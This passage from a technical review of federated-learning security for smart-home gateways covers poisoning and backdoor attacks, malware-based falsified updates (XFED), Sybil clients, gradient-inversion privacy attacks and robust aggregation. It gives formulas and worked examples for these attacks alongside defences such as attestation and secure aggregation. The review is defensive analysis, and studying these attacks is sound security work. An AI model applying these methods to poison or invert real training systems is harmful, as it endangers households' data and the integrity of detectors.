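| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The false updates did more damage with a tenth as many clients, but they require more access than data poisoning. An attacker can poison data by influencing what a gateway records, for example through a hijacked weather station, without compromising the gateway itself. Falsifying an update requires controlling the gateway's training software or convincingly impersonating a gateway.

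An owner who opens up a device may gain control of it, but controlling thousands of devices takes something like the hypothetical Android malware that *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes. The malware would arrive through an unknown vulnerability, a malicious app or a tampered software update, and check whether the phone takes part in federated learning. It would then install a rootkit, a program that gains deep control of the system and hides there, and change each model update before the phone sends it. Real malware has done comparable things. Secure boot and signed software updates could stop some versions of this attack.

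### Fake clients

An attacker doesn't need to break into any gateways if the server accepts computers that pretend to be gateways. Creating many false identities is called a Sybil attack. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that Sybil attacks are feasible against many open peer-to-peer systems, including file sharing and video streaming. Fake clients are cheap to run on virtual machines, and they don't have to train anything as long as they send numbers in the right format.

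If the maker has a million honest gateways, an attacker who adds $x$ fakes controls a share of $x/(1{,}000{,}000 + x)$, so reaching 1% takes about 10,100 fakes and reaching 20% takes 250,000. The maker can make this much harder by putting a different secret key in each gateway at the factory and accepting only updates signed with one of those keys. Each fake identity then requires another gateway, or at least the work of extracting another key. If the attacker copies one key to thousands of machines, their updates all appear to come from a single gateway.

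Another approach is to look for clients that behave too much alike. FoolsGold, a defence benchmarked by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, adds up each client's updates over many rounds and gives less weight to clients whose totals point in similar directions. It assumes that fake clients share a goal, so their updates are more alike than those of honest clients, whose data differ. But if a typical gateway takes part only once in 1,000 rounds, the server has almost no history to compare. The method also needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

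### Attackers that do not coordinate

Many attacks on defended servers assume that the compromised clients exchange information. The clients pool their honest updates to estimate how much deviation the server will tolerate, then all send nearly the same false update. A firewall may detect this communication, and if it runs through a single command server, losing that server can end the attack.

XFED, the attack that Mouri and colleagues propose, needs no such channel. Each compromised client works alone:

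1. It trains honestly and obtains a model $\phi$.
2. It looks at how much each weight changed between the shared models it has received, and takes the median change and the median deviation from it. From these it estimates a distance $\mu$ that should look normal to the server.
3. It moves its honest model by that distance towards zero and sends the result:

$$\phi_{\text{sent}} = \phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}$$

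If the honest weights are 3 and 4 and $\mu$ is 1, the client sends 2.4 and 3.2. All clients start a round from the same shared model, so their honest results are nearly the same. This probably explains why attackers push in almost the same direction even when they never communicate.

Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six data sets, usually with 20% of the clients compromised. For two of the image collections, accuracy changed as follows:

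| Server's rule | Handwritten digits: no attack | Points lost | CIFAR-10: no attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.0% | 81.4 | 86.5% | 76.5 |
| Median of each weight | 94.6% | 12.2 | 82.4% | 26.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 81.6% | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 84.3% | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 80.2% | 8.8 |

Multi-Krum averages the updates that lie closest to the others. FLTrust trains on a small trusted data set at the server and ignores updates that point away from its own. FLAME failed even though it had removed a backdoor in its developers' test when the attacker controlled 40% of the clients, so a defence that works against one kind of poisoning may do little against another.

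The team also varied the share of compromised clients from 1% to 30% on the handwritten digits. XFED broke five defences, including FLAME and FoolsGold, when 5% of clients were compromised, whereas the older attacks needed 20% to do so. In a simulation with 50,000 clients, 500 of which took part in each round, XFED again beat the other attacks in almost all cases except against FLTrust.

These results are less alarming for the gateways for three reasons. Most of the tests gave every client similar data. The attack also assumes that the server sends every new model to every client, and a gateway that takes part once in 1,000 rounds would have far less to base its estimate on. Most importantly, XFED sharply reduces the model's accuracy for everyone, so a maker that tests each new version on its own laboratory traffic would notice and could keep the old version in use. The attack could still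 stop the maker from improving its detector, but a backdoor is more dangerous to the households because it can pass this test.

XFED spares the attacker the work of coordination, but the attacker must still break into 200,000 gateways to control 20% of the fleet.

Mouri and colleagues reject the claim by Shejwalkar and colleagues that plain averaging is robust enough in practice. The two sets of results do not directly conflict, because Shejwalkar and colleagues base their claim on cases where at most 0.1% of devices are compromised. What share an attacker could realistically control is a separate question. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where the maker can collect trusted data, and the gateway maker could record some in its laboratory. But accuracy on the shopping task fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when they made the trusted data less balanced.

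### Servers, gateways and peers

The damage one compromised device can do also depends on how updates travel:

| Arrangement | Compromised node | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | One client | The shared model and its own data | Its own update |
| Gateways that combine updates | One gateway | The shared model and the updates of all its devices | The combined update, and the model its devices receive |
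| Peer-to-peer | One peer | The models or updates its neighbours send | What it sends to its neighbours |

In the first arrangement, the central server is the most powerful node because it can change the model for everyone, but it is a single machine that the maker can guard closely. Gateways that combine updates hold some of that power in places the maker cannot guard. Dang and colleagues describe these gateways as attractive targets for poisoning and for swapping in a false model.

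Suppose 20 office buildings each have 50 glass-break sensors that train a shared model, and the gateway in each building averages its sensors' updates before sending them on. If every update is limited to 0.5, one malicious sensor can shift a weight by at most 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005. A malicious gateway can report a false average of 0.5 and shift the weight by 0.5/20 = 0.025, which is 50 times as much. The server could require a signed update from each sensor, but then the gateway would have to forward all 50 and no longer save any bandwidth.

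Peer-to-peer training has no server. Each node averages its model with those of its neighbours, so a false model spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Suppose three nodes are in a row, with the attacker at one end. The attacker always sends a weight of 0.3, and the other two nodes start at 0. In an honest node's average, each neighbour's model counts for one third and the node's own model for the rest. After one round the middle node has 0.1 and the far node still has 0. After two rounds they have about 0.13 and 0.03. A central server averaging the same three starting values would have sent 0.1 to every node in the first round.

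The attacker's position therefore matters, whereas with a central server every client is equally close to all the others. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measure it with a score that requires no training runs:

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{b \in B} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ib}$$

$H$ is the set of honest nodes, $B$ is the set of compromised nodes, and $W$ is the matrix of weights that nodes give each other. The entry $(W^t)_{ib}$ is the influence that reaches node $i$ from node $b$ in exactly $t$ steps. The score is the average exposure of an honest node to compromised nodes over $T$ rounds, and the attacker looks for the set $B$ that maximizes the score.

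In the experiment, 50 nodes learned to recognise handwritten digits over 30 rounds, and five of them were compromised. These five added a white square to a fifth of their training images and labelled those images as zeros, but otherwise trained as instructed. In a network with a dense core and a sparse periphery, the backdoor's average success rate on the honest nodes was 17.0% when the compromised nodes were picked at random and 60.6% when the attacker chose them by the score. In a ring of small groups, where no node has a much better position than the others, choosing by the score raised the success rate only from 38.6% to 44.0%.

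These figures are for nodes that averaged everything they received and an attacker who knew the whole network. Syros and colleagues found that an attacker who sees only a fifth of the nodes can plant a backdoor. Their defence has each node apply a separate size limit to its neighbours' updates, so that the node's own data count for more. None of the six networks in the newer experiment had a central server, so the results can't tell us whether peer-to-peer training is safer than training with one. They do show that a test with randomly placed attackers can make a peer-to-peer system look much safer than it is.

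### What attestation can prove

The server cannot tell what code a gateway ran, so one defence is to require proof from the gateway. In attestation, a protected part of the device computes a fingerprint of the device's software and uses a secret key to sign it together with a fresh random number from the server. The random number prevents the device from resending an old answer. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the official version. A trusted execution environment goes further by running the training code in a protected area of the processor that the rest of the system is not supposed to be able to read or change.

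If this check works, it removes much of the benefit of falsifying updates. A gateway with altered training code fails it, and a virtual machine without a genuine key cannot pass as a gateway. The attacker then has to rely on poisoned data, which in the image experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues meant controlling 20% of the clients instead of 1%.

Attestation, like a signature on a sensor reading, does not show that the data are true. An attested gateway will still train on traffic from a hijacked weather station. If only the training code runs in the protected area, malware elsewhere on the gateway can also feed it invented traffic. A fingerprint taken at start-up cannot reveal whether an attacker later took over the genuine program through a flaw in it. Dang and colleagues add that trusted hardware has limited protected memory and depends on resisting side-channel attacks, which is a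 serious condition for a device that the attacker can take home.

Some devices also lack the necessary hardware. Recent phones generally have it, as do many laptops and servers. Gateways vary, and the maker may have to choose a suitable processor or add a security chip. Some newer microcontrollers offer TrustZone, but the NUCLEO, CY8CPROTO and DISCO boards use older ARM cores that lack it. A small chip can still attest in a simpler way if it has a protected secret key and a start-up program that nobody can rewrite, but this does not provide a protected area for training.

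## What updates reveal, and the cost of hiding them

Federated learning keeps a household's traffic on its gateway, but the gateway computes every update from that traffic. Anyone who runs the maker's server, or has broken into it, may be able to reconstruct the data from an update. An eavesdropper could try the same thing unless the connection is encrypted.

### Reading an input from one layer

Take a single neuron with a bias, whose output is $y = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$. By the chain rule, its gradients are

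$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}\,x_j$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives $x_j$ exactly, as *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) shows.

Suppose a gateway trains on one record of the past hour, in which a camera uploaded 12 MB, a glucose monitor connected 4 times and the front door opened 3 times. If $\partial \ell / \partial y$ is −0.2, the bias gradient is −0.2 and the weight gradients are −2.4, −0.8 and −0.6. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the original values of 12, 4 and 3. The gateway sends an update instead of a gradient, but after one training step the two differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in the division.

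With two records in the batch, their gradients add up. If the second record is 2, 0 and 15, with a $\partial \ell / \partial y$ of −0.3, the division gives 6, 1.6 and 10.2, which matches neither record. But many neurons use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero when the total is negative, and a record that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, the division recovers that record exactly.

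Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that this division can recover a single input to any fully connected layer (one in which every neuron receives every input), wherever the layer sits in the network. Most image networks start with convolutional layers, so the division gives the output of those layers instead of the picture.

Models that look up each word in a table of learned numbers leak information more simply, because training changes only the rows for words that occurred. If a traffic detector used such a table for its packet symbols, its updates would reveal which kinds of packet a home produced, even after many training steps.

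### Searching for data that match

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced an attack that doesn't depend on a particular layer. The attacker starts with a random input $x'$ and label $y'$, computes the gradient they produce on the shared model, and adjusts both to bring this gradient closer to the one the client sent:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell(F(x'; W), y')}{\partial W} - \nabla W \right\rVert^2$$

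Here $F$ is the model, $W$ its weights and $\nabla W$ the client's gradient. When the gradients match, the invented data usually resemble the real data. The attack recovered photographs of faces almost perfectly. It also recovered most of the words in three sentences after 30 adjustments. However, the networks had random, untrained weights, and the image network used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU.

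Geiping and colleagues removed some of these restrictions by comparing gradients by direction instead of distance, and by favouring smooth pictures. They recovered recognisable photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network, with each gradient computed from one photograph. When a client averaged the gradients of 100 pictures, several were still recognisable.

An attacker who needs the labels can often infer them from the update. In an ordinary classifier, the bias gradient for each class is the predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct class. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the third class is correct, the gradients are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7, so the negative value identifies the label. When a detector predicts the next packet, the label is itself part of the household's traffic, so the update reveals some of that traffic.

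### What makes reconstruction harder

Two systematic re-evaluations found these attacks much less effective under realistic training. In *On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) assumed a server that follows the protocol and only studies what it receives. They varied the number of training steps a client takes before sending its update. The table gives the perceptual difference (LPIPS) between the original and reconstructed pictures. They treat reconstructions scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

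| Local steps | 4 CIFAR-10 pictures, search over pixels | Same, with an image generator | 8 CIFAR-100 pictures, search over pixels | Same, with an image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Running several training steps before sending an update makes reconstruction harder, because each gradient after the first is computed from changed weights and the attacker receives only the total. Reconstruction also became difficult with batches of 30 or more images, or at resolutions of 64 × 64 and above. On one network, it failed after about 15 of 100 training rounds. Even successful attacks missed details, such as the time shown on a clock.

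Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reached a similar conclusion, but also found that reconstruction quality depends on what the attacker knows. When the attacker simulated the client's training with the correct settings, reconstructions after five passes over the data in batches of 16 scored 0.53 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. The score fell to 0.35 with the wrong settings and 0.13 without simulation. Du and colleagues consider these settings typically unavailable to the server, but the gateway maker knows them because it wrote the training program.

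Guo and colleagues recommend larger batches and more local steps, but for a fixed amount of data, larger batches mean fewer steps. In one pass over the same data, updating after every picture gave a similarity of 0.30, and updating after every 16 gave 0.51, presumably because there were fewer steps.

These results show the limits of particular attacks and do not guarantee privacy. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports recovering data after several training passes with several batches in each, and *SPEAR++* (2025) says the conditions under which such attacks are a realistic threat are still poorly understood.

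### Small data sets and revealing readings

Du and colleagues expect a practical client to hold thousands or tens of thousands of examples. A gateway with 3,000 packets, trained in batches of 32, takes 94 steps per pass, far more than they tested. A glass-break sensor that has stored eight loud noises might take one step. Small inputs also make the search easier. A day of hourly electricity readings has 24 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR picture.

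Even a rough reconstruction of sensor readings may be harmful. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues, 2026) lists sound, location, biometric signals, behaviour and detailed energy use among the sensitive data that IoT devices collect. A blurred graph of electricity use, for example, can still show that a house was empty all week. An attacker may not need to reconstruct anything, since earlier researchers had trained classifiers on gradients to detect whether a batch contained a record with a certain property. Most reconstruction experiments used pictures, so the risk to sensor readings is less well measured.

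The central detector is no more private from the maker than joint training, because each gateway sends the maker summaries of live traffic. Joint training is less private than training a model in the laboratory and installing it on the gateways, because its updates leak information about the household and the laboratory design sends the maker none.

### A server that alters the model

Unlike a passive attacker, who has to work with the model that training produces, an active attacker can send out a model designed to leak. In *Robbing the Fed*, an attack by Fowl's team that Guo and colleagues tested, the server adds a layer whose neurons activate at different levels of brightness. Suppose one neuron activates above 0.2 and the next above 0.4, and the batch contains pictures with brightness 0.3 and 0.5. Both pictures contribute to the first neuron's gradient, but only the brighter one contributes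 to the second's. Subtracting the second gradient from the first isolates the darker picture, and the division then recovers it exactly.

With 1,000 such neurons, the attack recovered 60 or 61 of 64 pictures from a single batch, including full-sized photographs. It also worked on trained networks. Guo and colleagues consider it impractical because a client would notice the extra layer. *ARES* (2026) claims to handle large batches without changing the architecture, so a check for unexpected layers would not catch it. Checking the weights is harder because normal training also changes them in every round.

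Who does the checking also matters, because the gateway runs the maker's software and a dishonest maker could release an update that uploads the raw traffic. Altering models makes more sense for an intruder who has taken over the training server but doesn't have the key that signs the gateways' firmware.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of the two adds and the other subtracts:

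| Client | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | +5 | −2 | | 3.3 |
| B | −0.1 | −5 | | +7 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.4 | | +2 | −7 | −4.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked update looks completely random.

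If C's battery dies after the masks are agreed, the server gets 3.3 + 1.9 = 5.2 instead of 0.2. The protocol therefore needs a recovery step in which the remaining clients help the server remove the leftover masks. Masking also makes uploads bigger, because the sum of 1,000 8-bit numbers can need 18 bits and every masked number has to be that long. For the glass-break sensor's 500,000 weights, this raises the upload from 0.5 MB to about 1.1 MB.

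The sum hides an update only if enough of the other clients are honest. If A and B work for whoever runs the server, they can subtract their own updates from the sum and learn C's.

### A sum that nobody can inspect

Suppose C is malicious and uses an update of 3.0 instead of 0.4. It sends 3.0 + 2 − 7 = −2.0, which looks as random to the server as −4.6 did. The sum rises from 0.6 to 3.2, but the server can't tell which update caused the increase. It can't limit the size of C's update or use the median, Multi-Krum or FLAME, which all compare individual updates. Model replacement becomes possible again unless the protocol checks sizes in some other way.

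The server can still test the new model on laboratory traffic, but that test can miss a backdoor. Hiding updates protects households from the server, but it also removes a defence against other households. This trade-off doesn't arise with a central detector trained on laboratory traffic.

One middle ground is to aggregate updates in small groups and compare the groups' sums. With 1,000 clients in 50 groups of 20 and 1% of clients compromised, about 82% of groups contain no attacker. With 5% compromised, only about 36% of groups are free of attackers, so a median over the groups could fail. Small groups also give each household less privacy, because its update is combined with 19 others instead of 999.

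### Different models for different clients

Secure aggregation does not stop a server from sending out an altered model. The brightness attack can work on a sum of updates, but each example then needs its own neuron, which *Scale-MIA* (2023) identifies as the attack's bottleneck. Attacking a thousand gateways with 3,000 packets each would require millions of neurons.

Pasquini and colleagues found a way around this in 2022. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the server sends different weights to different clients so that the sum leaks information about one target's update. For example, the server could send A and B a model in which one neuron has a bias of −1,000, so that it never activates on their data and their updates for its weights are zero. C receives a normal model. After the masks cancel, the sum for that neuron is C's update alone, and adding another thousand clients with the same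 disabled neuron wouldn't hide it.

C has no reason to be suspicious, because its own model is normal. One remedy is for each client to calculate its masks partly from a fingerprint of the model it received. If A and C have different models, their masks no longer cancel, and the server gets a meaningless sum. This takes little computation, even for a microcontroller, but it doesn't stop a server that sends the same harmful model to everyone.

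### Proving that an update is within bounds

A client can also prove that its update is no larger than the limit without revealing the update. It sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the update's values without disclosing them, and a proof that those values satisfy the limit. The server rejects any client whose proof fails.

This is a heavy load for small devices. Committing to one number takes roughly as much work as a key agreement, which runs in milliseconds on a microcontroller. At 5 milliseconds each, committing separately to 500,000 weights would take the glass-break sensor about 42 minutes, before it began any proofs. The commitments alone would take up 16 MB, at 32 bytes each. A gateway that needed 0.1 milliseconds for each would finish in under a minute. Committing to many weights together greatly reduces this load but adds complexity.

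Even then, the server has only a size limit, which a backdoor can satisfy.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one contributor from a result. Cartmell and Williams give the standard definition. A randomised procedure $A$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one data point, and any set of results $S$,

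$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

In federated learning, the "data point" should ideally be a household's entire contribution, since hiding one packet does little for a family that sends thousands. If a result has a 1% chance without a household's data, it has at most a 2.7% chance with that data when $\epsilon = 1$. When $\epsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no protection in this example. The $\epsilon$ values also accumulate when a household takes part in several rounds.

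The usual method is to limit the size of each update and add random noise to the sum. Suppose the chosen $\epsilon$ requires noise with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the sum by 1,000 gateways to get the average reduces this to 0.001, but with 20 gateways it is 0.05. A large fleet can therefore get the same privacy with much less loss of accuracy than a product with few customers. Dang and colleagues add that the noise can make a model less useful when each device has little data.

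Households that don't trust the server can add the noise themselves. If each of the 1,000 gateways adds noise of 1, the average has noise of 0.032, which is 32 times as much as when the server adds noise of 1 to the sum. With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum, so each gateway needs to add only about 0.032 to bring the total noise to 1. Even weak devices can easily generate this noise, but the guarantee weakens if many gateways drop out or skip this step.

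Adding enough noise to gradients to visibly stop reconstruction can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.001, their attack still worked, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.3% to 73.3%. At a variance of 0.01, the attack failed, but accuracy fell to 45.3%. They did not calibrate the noise to a value of $\epsilon$, so these figures show the trade-off for one attack, not the accuracy lost under a formal privacy guarantee.

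Du and colleagues got a better trade-off by rounding the updates to 2 bits, which stopped the attacks they tried and lowered accuracy by no more than 5%. Zhu and colleagues had lost over 22 percentage points with 8-bit rounding, so the loss evidently depends on how the rounding and training are done. Rounding is also not guaranteed to stop a better attack.

### Aggregation inside trusted hardware

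A server can instead combine the updates inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor. Each gateway checks an attestation of the code running there and encrypts its update so that only this code can read it. The code can limit the size of updates, reject outliers and add noise, and it releases only the new model. This largely resolves the conflict between privacy and inspection. The code can also sign each new model so that an intruder elsewhere on the server cannot substitute another one.

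The gateway or sensor needs only ordinary encryption and signature checks, and no protected area of its own. Most of the overhead is in the data centre. A running sum of updates with 500,000 weights takes 2 MB at 32 bits per weight, but a median over 1,000 clients may require holding all the updates in memory at once, which takes 2 GB. Protected memory can be limited. Side channels remain a danger, though a smaller one than on a gateway.

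Google was already using differential privacy in its federated systems in 2024, when Daly and colleagues proposed trusted execution environments to verify what the server does. A household would still depend on the chip's manufacturer, and on someone independent reading the code that the attested fingerprint identifies. Its gateway would also have to refuse a server that fails the check, and the gateway's maker writes the software that does this.

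## Differences between honest devices

Two gateways that both work properly can send very different updates because the homes they monitor differ. This makes a false update harder to recognise. It also means some rules meant to protect the shared model can damage it even when nobody is attacking.

### Kinds of difference

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is an independent draw from the same distribution. Data on separate devices are usually non-IID, because the distribution differs from one client to the next. Dang and colleagues list several forms, which would look like this in a fleet of gateways that learn from labelled traffic:

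| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Labels: how common each answer is | One home has had three infected devices, and most have had none |
| Features: what the inputs look like | The same camera sends larger packets over a faster connection |
| Quantity: how much data there is | One home has forty devices and another has a single smart plug |
| Meaning of labels: the right answer for the same input | A nightly upload to an unfamiliar server is a backup in one home and stolen video in another |

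A large enough model could in principle handle the first three, but it can handle the fourth only if it also learns something that tells the two homes apart, because the same input needs a different answer in each.

Devices also differ in processor, battery and connection, which affect whether and when an update arrives, while differences in data affect what an honest update contains. These two kinds of difference can be correlated. For example, if older gateways are slower and mostly sit in homes with older appliances, a server that drops slow gateways also loses data about those appliances.

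Researchers usually simulate non-IID data by dividing a standard data set unevenly among clients. A common method draws each client's mix of classes at random, and a parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the mixes differ. At $\alpha = 10$ the mixes are similar, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ many clients have only a few classes.

### Rules that replace the mean

Robust aggregation combines updates by a rule that limits the influence of bad ones. The coordinate-wise median takes each weight separately, sorts the values that the clients sent and keeps the middle one. Krum instead chooses one client's whole update. For each update $x_i$ it computes

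$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - b - 2$ updates closest to $x_i$, $n$ is the number of clients and $b$ is the number of attackers that the server allows for. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, which is the one with the closest neighbours.

These rules work well when honest clients send similar values. If four honest gateways send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for some weight and an attacker sends 50, the mean is 10.8, but the median and Krum both give 1.0.

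Suppose five honest gateways send −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1. The mean is −0.2 and the median is −1. Krum also gives −1, because an update of −1 has two identical neighbours and an update of +1 has only one. Under the median or Krum, the two homes that sent +1 have no influence on the result, and if their data stay the same, they will have none in the next round either.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed the same failure on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set). They trained a network on 20 honest clients, using data in which some digits were much more common than others. When every client had a similar mix of digits, Krum reached 97.95% accuracy and the median 97.72%. When the clients had different digits, Krum fell to 89.90% and the median to 80.36%, while plain averaging stayed at 98.75%.

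These scores overstate how well the models work. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that the scores correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches of examples didn't help, because a client that has only sevens computes its update from sevens alone, whatever the batch size.

Li (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, found the problem more widely. All eight rules in that comparison did significantly worse on non-IID data, and some failed without any malicious client. (The "Byzantine" in these titles describes a client that may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction.)

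### Attackers who copy an honest client

An attacker can exploit this weakness without sending abnormal values. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, every malicious client copies the update of the same honest client in every round. The server cannot filter out the copies by their content, because an honest client computed that update.

Suppose nine honest gateways send five values of +1 and four of −1, so the median is +1. If two attackers join and copy a gateway that sends −1, there are six values of −1 and five of +1. The median becomes −1, while the mean moves only from 0.11 to −0.09.

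In one experiment, 5 of 25 clients were malicious. When clients held similar data, every aggregation rule kept accuracy above 90%. When their data differed (non-IID), accuracy fell to 37.33% with Krum and 64.27% with the median, compared with 92.73% for plain averaging. The results show that a defence against one attack can make another much more effective. They do not justify using plain averaging, because a single client can defeat it by sending a large enough update.

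The attackers in this experiment could see what the honest clients sent, which encryption would normally prevent. An attacker who controls several gateways can get around this simply by letting one train honestly and having the others send its result, perhaps with a little noise so that the server doesn't detect exact duplicates.

The "a little is enough" attack is also more effective when honest updates differ more. The attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates for each weight and send $\mu - z\sigma$, where $z$ is a small constant. If the honest mean is 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $z$ is 1, they send 0.9. If $\sigma$ is 2, they send −1, which pushes the weight the wrong way but is no further from the mean than many honest values.

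The more weights a model has, the more an attacker can change one of them without exceeding the normal distance between honest updates. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of 500,000 weights, the Euclidean distance between them is $0.01 \times \sqrt{500{,}000}$, or about 7. An attacker can therefore change a single weight of an honest update by 7, and the result will be no further from that update than the other honest one is.

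Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, examined which updates aggregation rules accept, using the CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% of clients malicious. Rules that try to keep every honest update, such as Multi-Krum, accepted many more malicious ones when the data were non-IID. Stricter rules, such as the median, rejected the malicious updates but also discarded honest ones, and losing those lowered accuracy.

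One method applies a robust rule to small random groups of weights. It scores each client by its distance from the result in every group and adds up the scores. It then averages the updates from the clients with the lowest totals, keeping as many updates as there are honest clients. Because the scores are summed, an attacker who concentrates the change in one group may still get a low total.

### Why no rule can always be right

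Better rules can reduce these failures but cannot remove them altogether. The argument has four premises:

1. The server sees the updates but not the data or the training behind them.
2. It may know how many clients could be malicious, but not which ones.
3. Some honest clients have unusual data, and they may be as numerous as the attackers.
4. An attacker can send any update, including one that an honest client with unusual data would send.

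Suppose a weight of 0 best fits the data on 90 of 100 gateways, and the other ten send updates consistent with a weight of 1. If the ten belong to households with a dialysis machine, all 100 gateways are honest and the best compromise is the mean, 0.1. If they belong to an attacker who pretends to have such machines, the best weight is 0.

The server receives the same 100 updates in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer. That answer must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. More rounds of training don't help, because the attacker can keep imitating honest devices.

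The first premise does not hold for the central detector, because an engineer who finds strange traffic in a laboratory recording can check the equipment and see that it comes from a dialysis machine. Attestation would not give the gateway maker the same knowledge, because it does not show that the data are true. This is one of the clearest cases in which distributed training removes a defence, although the central detector will not have learned a dialysis machine's traffic if the laboratory did not have one.

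### How large the unavoidable error is

The size of the error depends on how much honest clients disagree. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure this with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Let $\nabla \ell_i$ be the gradient on client $i$'s data, $H$ the set of honest clients and $\nabla \ell_H$ their mean gradient. The two numbers must satisfy, for every setting $w$ of the weights,

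$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla \ell_i(w) - \nabla \ell_H(w) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla \ell_H(w) \rVert^2$$

$G$ accounts for the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the mean gradient is zero, and $B$ accounts for disagreement that grows with the mean gradient. For example, if one client's gradient is $w$ and the other's is 0, their mean is $w/2$ and the left-hand side is $w^2/4$, so $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 1$. Earlier bounds used only $G$ and cannot describe this case, because $w^2/4$ has no upper limit.

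With $b$ malicious clients out of $n$, Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{b\,G^2}{n - (2 + B^2)\,b}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the extra loss on the honest clients' data compared with the best possible model, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around that model. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, the factor that multiplies $G^2/8\mu$ is:

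| $B^2$ | Factor | Share of attackers at which every guarantee fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| 8 | No finite bound | 1/10 |

The last column is the breakdown point, $1/(2 + B^2)$. A group of 10 attackers could defeat 90 honest clients because most of those clients may have no data relevant to a particular question.

Suppose 80 gateways have no traffic that involves a certain weight, so their gradients for it are zero. Ten others send gradients that push the weight toward 0, and another ten send gradients that push it toward some other value $z$. The server is told that one group of ten is sending false gradients, but not which group. If each gateway in the honest group of ten has gradient $u$, the average over all 90 honest gateways is $u/9$. The mean squared deviation from this average is $8u^2/81$, eight times the square of the average, so $B^2 = 8$. The server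 has no basis for choosing between 0 and $z$, and the attackers can make $z$ as large as they like.

In a test on handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of a single digit and added between one and nine attackers. Four robust rules all failed once there were four attackers, just over a quarter of all clients. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to $B^2 = 2$. The test doesn't prove that this was the true limit, because a better rule than those known might tolerate more attackers.

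Later work asks how the error depends on the rule. It uses a coefficient $\kappa$, which compares the squared error of a rule's output with the spread of the honest updates:

$$\lVert \text{output} - \bar{x}_H \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_H \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{x}_H$ is the honest mean. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $b/(n-2b)$. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that the error that remains after long training is proportional to

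$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2}$$

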